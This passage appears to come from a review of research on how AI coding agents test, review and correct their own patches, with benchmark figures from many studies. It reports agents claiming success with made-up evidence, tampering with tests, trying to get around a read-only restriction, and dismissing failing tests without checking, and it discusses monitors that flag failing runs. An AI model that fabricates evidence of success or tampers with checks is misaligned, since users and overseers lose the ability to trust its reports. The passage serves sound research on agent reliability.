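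Agents rarely acted on a failing self-test either. In 367 stages the last self-test failed, and in 321 of them the agent declared the failure unrelated to its work or older than its change. It had checked this claim in only 23 of the 321, by running the same test on the code from before the stage. Many of the dismissals may have been right, since 45.2% of the stages with a failing final self-test passed the hidden tests. But one more test run, on the earlier code, would have shown whether a failure was old or new.

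Unfair hidden tests, which explain the mismatch for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, probably don't explain it here. Wang and colleagues sampled 60 stages that started from sound code and failed the hidden tests, even though the agent's own checks covered every requirement and passed. The specification stated the first hidden-test expectation that the code failed to meet in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and the starting code implied it in the other 14, so the agents could have known what to test for. Among all 239 such stages, the most common cause was wrong logic or a misread specification (54.4%), so a test could cover a requirement and still expect the wrong answer. The next most common was a missed case or an unfinished feature (24.3%).

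Agents often keep working after a self-test passes. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its first passing self-test.

### Review by another model

A second model might catch bugs that the first one missed. In Farrag's tests, recent models missed under 1% of the bugs in short benchmark programs, but models did much worse on a harder test in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026). That test paired each wrong implementation that an agent had submitted as finished with a correct one by the same agent for the same request. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reviewed the code and could write and run tests before accepting or rejecting it. On average they were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while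 the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

Reliable outside feedback helped even when it contained very little information. Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment gave agents 20 requests in a row on the same code. Without feedback, 51% of these chains ended with every hidden test passing. This rose to 59% when agents were told after each failed request only that verification had failed, and had one round to repair their work. But the share of chains in which the agent broke a working test at some point also rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, and each chain took 47 to 294 more model calls. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, one round of feedback naming the failing tests helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message.

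The same experiment suggests that recent models handle false alarms better than the models in the ACL study. Cuadron and Gupta randomly told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that correct work had failed, and the work still passed after about 98% of the needless repair rounds. But their message did not include a wrong expected output, which did the most damage in the older study.

### Training a separate test writer

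If a patch and its test are wrong because of the same misreading, one remedy is to have a different agent write the test. ExecCritic, which Tao and colleagues presented in September 2026, uses one agent to write tests and another to make repairs. The test agent reads the issue and the original code but never sees a patch. It has five tries to write a test that fails on the original code, as a test for an unfixed bug should. The harness checks this by running the test, then freezes the accepted test so that the repair agent can't weaken it to make its patch pass.

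The repair agent writes a first patch without the test. If the patch fails the test, the agent receives the output and revises the patch, up to five times. The run ends when a patch passes, but the agent may also submit a failing patch if it judges the test to be wrong. When no test qualifies, the first patch goes straight to the benchmark's grader.

In one case, a Django function was supposed to raise an error if one of its arguments had the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only if the argument counted as true in Python, so it skipped the check for an empty list, which counts as false. The frozen test called the function with an empty list and expected an error, and its failure led the repair agent to the one-line correction.

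A test that fails on the original code may still be wrong, since a test that expects the wrong behavior also fails there. Tao and colleagues therefore measured how often a test failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix. They used Qwen3.5-35B for both the test-writing agent and the repair agent. They trained the test writer on 5,000 recorded runs by a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning to reward tests that accepted correct patches and rejected wrong ones. Before this training, the model wrote tests that failed on the original code and passed on the fix for 22.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Afterward, it did so for 62.2%. They trained the repair agent separately to write better first patches and to use test results.

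The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, averaged over three repair runs. In the last row, the feedback comes from the benchmark's own tests for the new behaviour, which a real agent would not have.

| Source of the test | Tests that met the standard | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, first patch only | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen3.5-35B | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
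| Trained Qwen3.5-35B | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Benchmark's own tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Weak tests lowered either repair agent's score by about four percentage points compared with having no test. With the trained test writer, feedback added 2.9 points for the untrained repair agent and 4.3 for the trained one. The system's overall gain, from 61.2% to 72.6%, is larger because 7.1 of the 11.4 points come from better first patches. GPT-5.6's tests met the standard much more often than the trained Qwen's but added only about one more point.

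Tao and colleagues did not give the agent without tests an equal budget for further attempts, so the results don't show that revision works better than starting again. Starting again would not avoid the problem of test quality, though, because the agent would still need a way to choose between its patches.

Stronger models also benefit, but less on harder tasks. With GPT-5.6 as both test writer and repair agent, feedback from the generated tests raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, it raised the score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while feedback from the benchmark's own tests would have raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that the generated tests cover too little of the required behaviour. Each one focuses on a single behaviour, but a typical Pro task has three hidden tests for new behaviour, compared with one in Verified.

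Systems probably differ in how good a test must be before it helps. *REAgent* (2026), a system for resolving software issues, raised the share of correct tests from 13% with plain prompting to between 23% and 46%, and its developers report that imperfect tests can still improve results substantially. Their standard is stricter than ExecCritic's, because tests for existing behaviour must also pass throughout, so the two systems' percentages can't be compared directly.

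### Acting on clear evidence

A better test helps only if the agent responds to the result. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied this response separately by using faults whose evidence leaves little doubt. They took 102 repair tasks and introduced one of twelve faults into the agent's environment. Six of the faults, such as a read-only source folder, block the work until someone else intervenes. The others prevent testing but still allow edits, clear up after a retry, or remove the reported bug before the agent starts. Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps.

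For each lasting fault, fixed rules identify the step at which the agent has seen enough to know what is wrong. For a read-only folder, this is the step at which the agent, after a refused edit, either checks who owns the files or tries to change the permissions and is refused. The study calls the distance between this step and the agent's response to the evidence the evidence-action gap.

On the six blocking faults, 98.6% of runs collected sufficient evidence, on average by about step 7.5. The agents then made 38.9 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued until they hit the step limit, although the agents could have ended the run at any time by reporting unverified work. Some runs tried to get around the restriction or tampered with existing tests, and every case that the researchers detected came after the agent had sufficient evidence. By contrast, an agent can respond to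 an error in the program itself by editing the code.

The researchers then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a human and told them when to use it. The share of runs that reached the step limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the number of tool calls made after the agent had sufficient evidence fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The agents gathered the evidence no sooner than before, but they acted on it sooner. The effect varied by model. Kimi K2.5 reached the limit 73 percentage points less often, whereas Qwen3-Coder 30B seldom used the tool. For that model, the researchers added a monitor to the harness that reminded the agent of the evidence it had already collected. On a separate set of blocked tasks, the share of runs in which the agent asked for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. Once a request had led to a repaired environment, the agent could finish the task, and its success rate rose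 from 7.6% to 21.8%.

The tool for handing over to a human also led some agents to give up too soon. One of the temporary faults made the sandbox fail twice and then work again. In ten runs, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi K2.5, the agent asked for human help and submitted an empty patch, although another retry would have let it continue. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

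## Why do some corrections rescue a run while others go nowhere?

In the experiments with blocked environments, the researchers had planted the faults and knew what an agent should conclude. In ordinary work, the agent has to find the cause of the trouble itself, and most runs involve some trouble. *Unveiling Pitfalls* (Chen, Ma and Jiang, 2025) counted Python errors in 3,977 runs by eight agents on SWE-bench Verified. Agents solved 58.6% of tasks in runs with one or two errors and 53.8% in runs with none. Success fell sharply only when errors accumulated, to 22.6% in runs with more than 20. Harder tasks probably cause both more errors and more failures, so these counts can't explain why some agents recover, which requires reading the runs step by step.

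### Decisive errors and lock-in

Zhao and colleagues read 1,794 complete runs on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks for *Failure as a Process*; 1,184 of the runs failed. The runs used seven 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in three harnesses (mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands and Terminus 2). Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people checked every failed run independently and settled the final labels.

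The annotators marked three points in each failed run. The decisive error is the mistake that determines the failure, and it need not be the agent's first. Lock-in is the point after which the agent never returns to a correct path. The first visible sign is the earliest output that shows something has gone wrong.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command meant to find the repository and move into it with cd, which changes folders. The move failed without printing anything. A successful cd also prints nothing, so the agent could not tell from the output whether it had moved, but it carried on as if it were inside the repository. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6. The agent then wrote the whole site in the wrong folder and saw no error until step 23, when it tried to save its work with Git, the version-control program, and got an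 error that the folder was not a repository. Printing the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

Agents in failed runs usually had little time to correct themselves, since the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step. In 39% of failed runs there was no gap, though in 239 runs it was longer than ten steps. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for lock-in and about 16 for the first visible sign.

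These gaps depend on how the annotators defined lock-in. They identified it in hindsight as the point after which the agent never correctly recovered, which doesn't prove that recovery had become impossible. In the website run, for example, the agent could in principle have moved its files into the repository at step 23. The median gap of one step therefore shows how quickly agents commit to a mistake, but an outside correction might still work after lock-in.

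In 57.9% of the failed runs, the information needed to avoid the decisive error was available, but the agent ignored, forgot or misread it. Missing knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8%, and obstacles in the environment for most of the rest. The most common single cause (30.7%) was an unchecked assumption. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder in a system directory and got the message "sudo: not found", which means only that sudo, a program for running commands as administrator, isn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder in its home directory instead. It then confirmed that the folder's access rules were correct. The check didn't catch the wrong location because it relied on the same assumption as the work, as an agent's self-written tests often do.

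### Recoveries that worked and recoveries that didn't

Successful and failed runs differ more in whether the agent responds to errors in time than in whether it makes them. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. These recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts at recovery. Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but agents responded to at least one signal in time, meaning before lock-in, in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones.

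The definitions explain part of both gaps. A failed recovery continues until the agent gives up or runs out of steps, so it tends to be longer than one that ends in a fix. Visible signs typically came about four steps after lock-in, so agents in many failed runs may have had nothing to respond to in time. The 37% therefore includes both agents that ignored a signal and agents that received it too late.

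The table shows what agents mostly did after lock-in. Wasted steps are all the steps that failed runs took after that point.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
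| Claims success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

In 82% of failed runs, the agent kept going. Repairing the wrong problem took 39% of the wasted steps, more than any other behaviour. In these runs the agent recognises that something is wrong and tries one plausible repair after another, but more attempts don't help because they all start from the same wrong diagnosis. The waste may be larger, since Zhao and colleagues left out runs that timed out, and some of those were probably long repair loops.

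Agents also invented evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, including runs where this wasn't the main behaviour. In 84% of those cases, they began doing so at or after lock-in. An agent's report that it has recovered is therefore weak evidence, particularly late in a run.

### Spotting a failing run while it is under way

A second model that recognised lock-in as it happened could interrupt the agent before most of the waste. To test this, Zhao and colleagues cut 600 runs, half of them failures, at various points and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether each run had already locked in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the core requirements. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in. The requirements helped most where the agent had ignored one of them, raising the share caught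 from 3% to 22%. The monitor could at best confirm a failure, which limits what automatic stopping can save (see "How can agents spend less without losing useful corrections?").

Diagnosing a run after it ends is easier but still unreliable. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models to mark the faulty steps in recorded coding runs. Given the raw record, GPT-5 found 21% of them, and only 17% of the steps it marked were faulty. When a tool first arranged the record as a tree, grouping steps by the changes they made, GPT-5 found 51%, and 45% of the steps it marked were faulty.

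*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how much a good diagnosis helps, using simulated office work such as refunds and stock corrections instead of code. A diagnosing model read a failed run, chose one step and proposed a different action for it. The researchers restored the environment to that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue. To discount lucky second tries, they subtracted the agent's success rate when they replayed its own action at the same step. On 62 failures that agents almost never recovered from unaided, a single action chosen by the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points. A strong model did 17.1 points worse when forced to intervene at the last step than when it chose the step itself.

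GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at explaining a finished failure, but the weakest of five at intervening during a run whose outcome it didn't know. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower when supervising live than in hindsight.

### Faulty claims behind wrong patches

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, looked for misdiagnosis in the reasoning that coding agents write out before they act. They gave 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks to four open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, two from the DeepSeek family (V3.2 and V4.1-Flash) and two from the Qwen family (3.6-27B and 3.8-27B). These models' full reasoning is visible, whereas commercial providers usually hide it. The agents solved the task in 212 of the 400 runs and submitted a wrong patch in the other 188.

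GPT-5.6 Luna extracted every checkable claim that coding agents made about their tasks, such as what a function returns or what the issue requires. An agent built on the same model then compared each claim with the original code, the task description and the documentation. The average run contained 191 claims, and at least 9.6% of them were false. The error rate was 5.5% for claims about the requirements, 13.5% for claims about the existing code and 14.7% for claims about whether a proposed fix would work. In most false claims, the function or file existed but the agent misdescribed its behaviour.

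A false claim is a poor sign of failure, because 96.7% of the solved runs also contained at least one. Sometimes the agent later came across evidence against the claim and dropped it, and sometimes the patch didn't depend on it. The researchers therefore started from each failed patch, wrote an edit that would make it pass, and searched the agent's reasoning for false claims that had led to the defects. They found 182 such claims, with at least one in 127 of the 188 failed runs (67.6%). Only about one in 26 of the false claims in the failed runs was linked to a defect.

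They then replayed each failed run up to the moment before submission, sent the agent a message correcting one of these claims, and let it revise its patch. In 162 of 182 replays (89.0%), the agent fixed the defect linked to that claim. The median revision changed 13 lines, compared with 101 for the original patches. In one task from the automation tool Ansible, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had claimed that after any failed check of a firewall rule, the program must also check whether the chain (the list that holds the rule) exists. Only user-defined chains need that extra check. After the correction, the agent skipped it for built-in chains and solved the task.

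Most corrections didn't solve the task. Of the 182 replays, 21 (11.5%) ended with a patch that passed all the hidden tests. Correcting every linked claim in a run rescued 22 of the 188 failed runs, which would raise the average success rate from 53.0% to 58.5%. Many patches had other defects, some of which came from careless editing and left no false claim in the reasoning. On average, fixing the defects linked to false claims accounted for 40.1% of the changes a patch needed. In other cases, the hidden tests didn't cover the repaired behaviour. For example, an agent working on the forum software NodeBB had to reserve certain tags for privileged users and guessed that tags were case-sensitive. NodeBB converts all tags to lower case, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing it in capitals, but the tests don't check for this.

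The 89.0% shows what agents do with a correct diagnosis, not whether they can reach one. The people who wrote the corrections had seen which hidden tests failed. The replays also lacked a control in which the agent got a neutral message, such as a request to recheck its patch, so some of the 21 rescues may have come from the extra chance alone. But the agents made small changes where the correction pointed, which an extra chance alone explains less well. An automatic checker could probably supply some of these corrections, since the checking agent had already rejected 150 of the 182 claims without seeing the patches or the test results. But it would also report about 25 harmless false claims for each one that mattered.

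### Reasoning about what code will do

An agent can also catch a wrong assumption if it is made to work out what the code will do before it acts. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes DeskCheck, a system that makes the agent do this at four stages. To locate a bug, the agent picks routes through the program and traces each one with a concrete input, without running anything. After writing a patch, it predicts what the patch will do on chosen inputs and compares that with what the issue asks for. It then lists the requirements and traces the patch against each. Finally, it works out inputs and correct outputs for unusual cases, then writes and runs the tests.

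Tracing helps when a test is hard to set up. In another Ansible task, a new function had to raise an error if a program called it from its parent process (the process that starts the others). MiniMax-M3 in mini-SWE-agent wrote a nearly correct patch with the wrong condition, tried for 14 steps to set up a test with several processes, failed, and submitted the patch untested. In DeskCheck, the same model wrote the same first patch, then traced a call from a parent process, saw that it would not raise an error, and corrected the condition.

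The table compares DeskCheck with each model's baseline harness on all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. The baseline was a system built on Claude Code for Claude Haiku 4.5 and mini-SWE-agent for the other two models. The cost per solved task is calculated from the study's rounded figures.

| Model | Solved, baseline | Solved, DeskCheck | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
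| MiniMax-M3 | 54.7% | 65.3% | $0.41 → $0.52 | $0.75 → $0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.1% | 59.4% | $0.08 → $0.10 | $0.15 → $0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.8% | 51.2% | $1.31 → $1.59 | $3.06 → $3.11 |

DeskCheck solved 6 to 11 more tasks per hundred for an extra $0.02 to $0.28 per task attempted. The added reasoning raised the cost by a slightly larger proportion than the success rate, so the average cost per solved task rose slightly. Each additional solved task cost about $0.30 to $3.40, which would still be a bargain for most users because a wrong patch costs far more in developer time.

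Liu and colleagues also tested how much the added reasoning helped at each stage, using MiniMax-M3 on 100 of the tasks and keeping the rest of the system unchanged. With no added reasoning, the system solved 53%, the same as mini-SWE-agent. Adding it in turn to the search for the bug, the revision of the first patch and the check against the requirements raised this to 56%, 58% and 61%. Each of those gains is two or three tasks and could be chance. The largest gain, from 61% to 68%, came from working out the correct outputs before writing tests. That fits the earlier evidence that wrong expected outputs are a main weakness of self-written tests.

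The experiment also roughly compares DeskCheck with simply trying again. Across the three models, DeskCheck solved 220 tasks that the baseline had failed. The researchers gave the baseline two more attempts at each of these, and it solved 37, or 17%. The comparison somewhat favors DeskCheck, because they didn't rerun it on the same tasks to see how many of its own successes were lucky. DeskCheck also failed 36 tasks that the baseline had solved. Even so, better reasoning seems to have helped solve tasks that the baseline mostly still failed after two more attempts.

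### Diagnosis or more attempts?

An agent that finds the faulty code can still fail to fix it, because it also has to understand what the code does wrong and what it should do instead. In *Beyond Localization* (2026), researchers gave three repair systems the true location of each fault in the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The number of solved tasks rose from 84 to 121, from 88 to 129 and from 98 to 117, so all three systems still failed more than half. In *Coherence Collapse* (2026), Kim, Wang and colleagues found a similar limit in full agents. Agents using GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or one of the three most capable of the five Qwen3 models tested had edited the right functions in 60% to 69% of their failed runs in SWE-agent and OpenHands.

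Even a correct explanation often fails to rescue a run. *Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested PROBE, a system that examines the record of a failed run, names a cause and writes instructions for the next attempt. In 257 failed runs across code repair, office workflows and cloud services, PROBE named the right cause 65.4% of the time, but the next attempt succeeded only 21.8% of the time. The best alternative achieved 9.3%. Attempts can fail partly because agents don't follow the advice. When guidance from *Wink* failed to correct a coding agent, the agent had disregarded the instructions in 37% of the cases its developers examined.

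When the agent has to diagnose itself, the advantage over a plain retry becomes hard to detect. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retried 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini to repair real Python bugs, starting each time from the original code. The agent solved 29.8% with no information about the failure. It solved 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points more when given the record of the failed attempt, a lesson the model had written about it, an automatic summary of the test failures, or both the lesson and the summary, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The lesson did no better than the record it summarised, although it required an extra model call. Some of the gains also shrank when the researchers ran each project's full test suite, because agents that had seen the earlier test output broke something else more often.

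The bug itself mattered more than any of this. Of the 181 failures, the agent solved 17 under all five conditions and 63 under none. Neither another attempt nor the model's own explanation of what had gone wrong was enough to fix those 63.

An accurate diagnosis matters more than the number of repairs. Repairs aimed at the wrong cause were the largest source of waste in the terminal runs, while a single accurate correction led agents to fix the linked defect in nine cases out of ten. Agents' own explanations of their failures are much less dependable, and using them doesn't clearly beat simply starting over. When a repair fails, the agent is probably better off testing the assumption behind it than making another edit. It could print the current folder, read the function it has only guessed about, or trace one concrete input. If the check turns up no new cause, starting again makes more sense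 than a third repair based on the same theory.

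## What happens when an agent keeps working after its code is right?

An agent can't check its patch against the hidden tests, which run only after it stops, so it may keep working after the patch is correct. Cim and colleagues measured this delay as termination lag, the number of steps an agent takes after its patch first passes the hidden tests. In their main experiments, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in a solved run came after the first correct patch, depending on the model and the benchmark.

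### Finding the first correct patch

Cim and colleagues placed a logging program between the agent and the model. Before passing on each request, the program saved the agent's current patch without changing the agent's files. After the run, the researchers ran the benchmark's official tests on every distinct patch. The agent never saw the results, so the measurement couldn't affect its behaviour.

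The main experiments used two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Laguna-XS.2, in the OpenHands harness. Both attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 300 in SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also ran on Verified, and Seed-OSS-36B ran on SWE-bench Pro. Each model had one attempt per task.

On Verified, Qwen3-Coder's solved runs reached a correct patch at a median of step 30 and stopped at a median of step 48. The median lag between those points, measured run by run, was 16 steps, or 35% of the run. Laguna's median lag was 57 steps, or 60%. On Multilingual, the lag was 37% of the run for Qwen3-Coder and 54% for Laguna. The two commercial models finished much sooner. Haiku had a correct patch by step 9 and worked for 10 more steps (54% of the run), while GPT-6 Luna worked for 6 more steps after its patch was correct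 (36%).

In the one comparison available, the harness made little difference to the share of the run taken up by the lag. On Verified, Qwen3-Coder solved fewer tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands (32.4% against 43.8%), but its median lag took up a similar share of the run (37% against 35%). In OpenHands, its lag also varied little from task to task, with a median of 16 steps and only one solved run in ten going past 22. This looks more like a fixed closing routine than a response to the particular patch, though Cim and colleagues didn't test this.

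After the first correct patch, agents spent most of their steps checking their work. Verification, mainly running tests, took 48% to 63% of these steps, and exploration, which includes rereading the changes, took another 15% to 29%. Further edits to the source code took only 2% to 6%, except for Seed-OSS on SWE-bench Pro (19%). The rest were reasoning, deleting temporary files and submitting. These late steps also cost more than early ones because the context has grown by then (see "What does a longer run cost in tokens, money and energy?").

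### Gains and losses after the first edit

An agent that keeps working can turn a wrong first edit into a correct patch, but it can also break a correct patch. The table shows how often each happened, as a share of the runs that reached a correct patch, including those that later broke it.

| Model and benchmark | Needed more than the first edit | Broke a correct patch, then restored it | Broke a correct patch and ended wrong |
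|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 18% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 34% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 30% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 52% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS, Pro | 62% | 17% | 4% |

In every setting, runs that needed more than the first edit outnumbered runs that ended by losing a correct patch by at least four to one. But the first column overstates how much agents correct themselves. Cim and colleagues recorded the first patch after the first change to the source code, which may be only part of a planned fix. An agent that has to alter three files, one per step, can't pass the hidden tests after the first step, even if it makes no mistakes. This probably explains some of the 62% on SWE-bench Pro, where the reference fixes average four files. The same reasoning applies to the middle column, because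 an agent that reorganises working code in two edits may break it after the first.

The shares leave out runs that never reached a correct patch. Cim and colleagues also give the share of all tasks solved for the two main models, so we can estimate each model's score at three stopping points.

| Model and benchmark | Stop after the first edit | Agent's own stop | Stop at the first correct patch |
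|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 36% | 44% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 16% | 22% | 24% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 41% | 56% | 59% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 25% | 48% | 52% |

Stopping after the first edit would have lowered these agents' scores by 6 to 23 percentage points. Perfect stopping would have added about 4 points at most, and less than half a point for Qwen3-Coder on Verified. Almost all of its benefit would have been in saving steps.

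### Why the extra steps are not all waste

In solved runs, the share of steps after the first correct patch is the most that better stopping could save. To stop exactly there, an agent would need the results of tests it can't see. It has only its own tests and judgement, which were weak guides in the *FEATUREARC* experiments and in Cuadron and Gupta's review test.

An agent also has good reason to check its first edit. In the four settings above, that edit solved the task in only 16% to 41% of all attempts, so it was more likely wrong than right. An agent that checks every patch will run some checks on patches that need no change. Cim and colleagues count those checks as lag, but checking every patch is also how the agent catches the wrong ones. The case for checking is weaker for a model whose first edit usually solves the task. Success rates on Verified may overstate how often that happens,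 because some of these models have seen the fixes in training.

A missed mistake can also do more harm at work than on a benchmark with separate tasks. Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed 95% of requests given separately, but only 51% when each request built on the last. The agents did worse in the chains because they carried missed mistakes into later requests, not because they wrote worse code. Some late steps may also improve a patch in ways that Cim and colleagues didn't measure, such as tidying the code or handling a case the hidden tests omit, since they scored only whether those tests passed.

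Agents check their work because they are uncertain, but that hardly explains why Laguna took 57 further steps on Verified while Qwen3-Coder took 16. Some of that difference is probably avoidable, but it is hard to find a rule that reduces it without cutting the checks that matter (see "How can agents spend less without losing useful corrections?").

### Correct fixes that agents overwrite

Few runs produce a correct patch and then end with a wrong one, but these are the clearest case of harm from extra work. Kim and colleagues looked for them in a much larger set of 16,758 runs, from seven models (two from the GPT-5 family and five from Qwen3) in three harnesses. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and PolyBench Verified, a benchmark with 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. The researchers' method, TRAJEVAL, extracts the files an agent opened and the functions it read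 and edited, then compares them with the reference fix.

To find out why agents fail after editing the right functions, researchers used fixed rules to sort 914 such failures from SWE-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. In 363 of them (39.7%), the agent reached the right code and then lost its progress, a pattern the researchers call coherence collapse. In 266 of these, the agent thrashed, meaning it edited the right file at least three times and none of those edits survived in the final patch. In the other 97, an earlier edit overlapped with the reference fix by more than half, and a later edit overwrote or damaged it.

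Not all of those 97 runs lost a working solution. When Kim and colleagues compared the overwritten edits with the reference fix piece by piece, 5 were identical to it, 25 were close, 66 matched in part and one was unrelated. The five identical edits all passed the official tests. The seven models solved about 1,570 tasks in SWE-agent on the same benchmark, so these five cases are roughly 0.3% of the runs that held a working fix, or 2% if all the close matches would have passed too. Cim and colleagues' range of 1% to 8% is higher partly because they ran the tests on every patch, whereas comparing text with the reference fix misses correct patches that solve the problem in another way.

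Agents thrashed more in longer failed runs, but they overwrote nearly correct fixes about equally often in short and long ones. Coherence collapse occurred in 21.7% of the shortest quarter of failed runs and 63.7% of the longest quarter, and thrashing accounted for nearly all of the increase. An overlong context is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of overwriting, and a lower step limit probably would not prevent it. Coherence collapse also occurred in other languages, making up 32.3% of 455 comparable failures on PolyBench and 42.1% of those in JavaScript.

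The rules used for these counts classify failures by what happened to the code, not by why the agent changed it. A second annotator applied them to 100 failures and agreed on the broad category in 90. An agent may discard a good fix because its own test wrongly failed, but Kim and colleagues didn't check for this.

The researchers also tested whether it helps to confirm that an agent has found the right file. In one experiment, GPT-5 received a message whenever it opened a file that the reference fix changes, and its solve rate on the 500 tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points. No real user could supply that message, because it requires knowing the fix. The researchers then replaced the reference fix with a vote, confirming a file if at least three of the other six models had opened it on the same task. GPT-5 solved 39 tasks it had failed without confirmation and failed 24 it had solved, a net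 rise of 3 points that could be chance. Only about half of the files confirmed by the vote were the right ones.

### Reviews that break correct programs

Developers often ask a second agent to review what the first one wrote. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as both writers and reviewers. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run any code. It returned either the unchanged draft or a new version as the final program.

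| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Solved, before and after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |

The break-even formula from the repair experiments explains the pattern. When Opus reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, it fixed 79% of the wrong ones and broke 6% of the correct ones. At those rates, a review helps on average as long as fewer than about 93% of the drafts are correct, and only 72% were. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's drafts, the break-even point was about 71%, but 91% of the drafts were already correct. The 71% figure is rough because Opus wrote only ten wrong drafts.

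Even the helpful reviews raised the cost per solved problem. GPT-5.5 alone cost about $0.27 for each problem it solved, compared with $0.37 when it reviewed itself and $0.49 when Opus reviewed it. Opus alone cost $0.25 per solve and solved more problems than any pair except Opus reviewing itself, which solved the same number at a higher cost.

Xiang and colleagues read some of the harmful reviews and noticed that the reviewer tended to rewrite a draft instead of making a small change. In one, GPT-5.5 replaced Opus's working method for finding a running median with a different data structure, and the new program failed. In another, GPT-5.5 reviewed its own draft and deleted a condition that protected an edge case. Xiang and colleagues didn't count how often reviewers rewrote drafts. Their prompt may have encouraged rewriting, since it required a complete program and didn't require the reviewer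 to decide first whether the draft needed changing.

An agent is less likely to break correct code when it can see test results. In *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026), seven models wrote programs for three Python benchmarks. Each model then revised its original programs separately in two ways, once using only its own criticism and once using feedback from running the code. Self-criticism lowered the score in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 8.1 points. Feedback from running the code raised the score in 16 combinations, by up to 9.6 points, left it unchanged in the other five, and rarely led a model to break a correct program. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* likewise reports no reliable improvement from self-criticism on LiveCodeBench. J. Kim's *Understanding Regression in Code Self-Refinement* (2026) found that self-criticism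 without running the code can also break programs that already pass their tests.

Farrag ran the fixes that reviewers proposed for programs labelled correct. Of 406 fixes, 17.5% failed the tests or didn't run. Some of the programs turned out to have real bugs. Excluding those programs left 121 fixes, of which 28.9% failed the tests or didn't run. Since the reviewers rejected only 5.9% of the correct programs, applying every fix would have damaged fewer than 2% of them. The risk is therefore small on short functions with recent models, but higher on the harder problems that Xiang and colleagues used.

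An agent that can run code may still test the wrong thing. Farrag also gave 300 programs to OpenAI's Codex agent, with GPT-6.2 Astra as the model and permission to run Python. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs, but it rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct. It ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only a fix it had written, so the results couldn't have shown that the original program already worked.

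### False complaints about finished work

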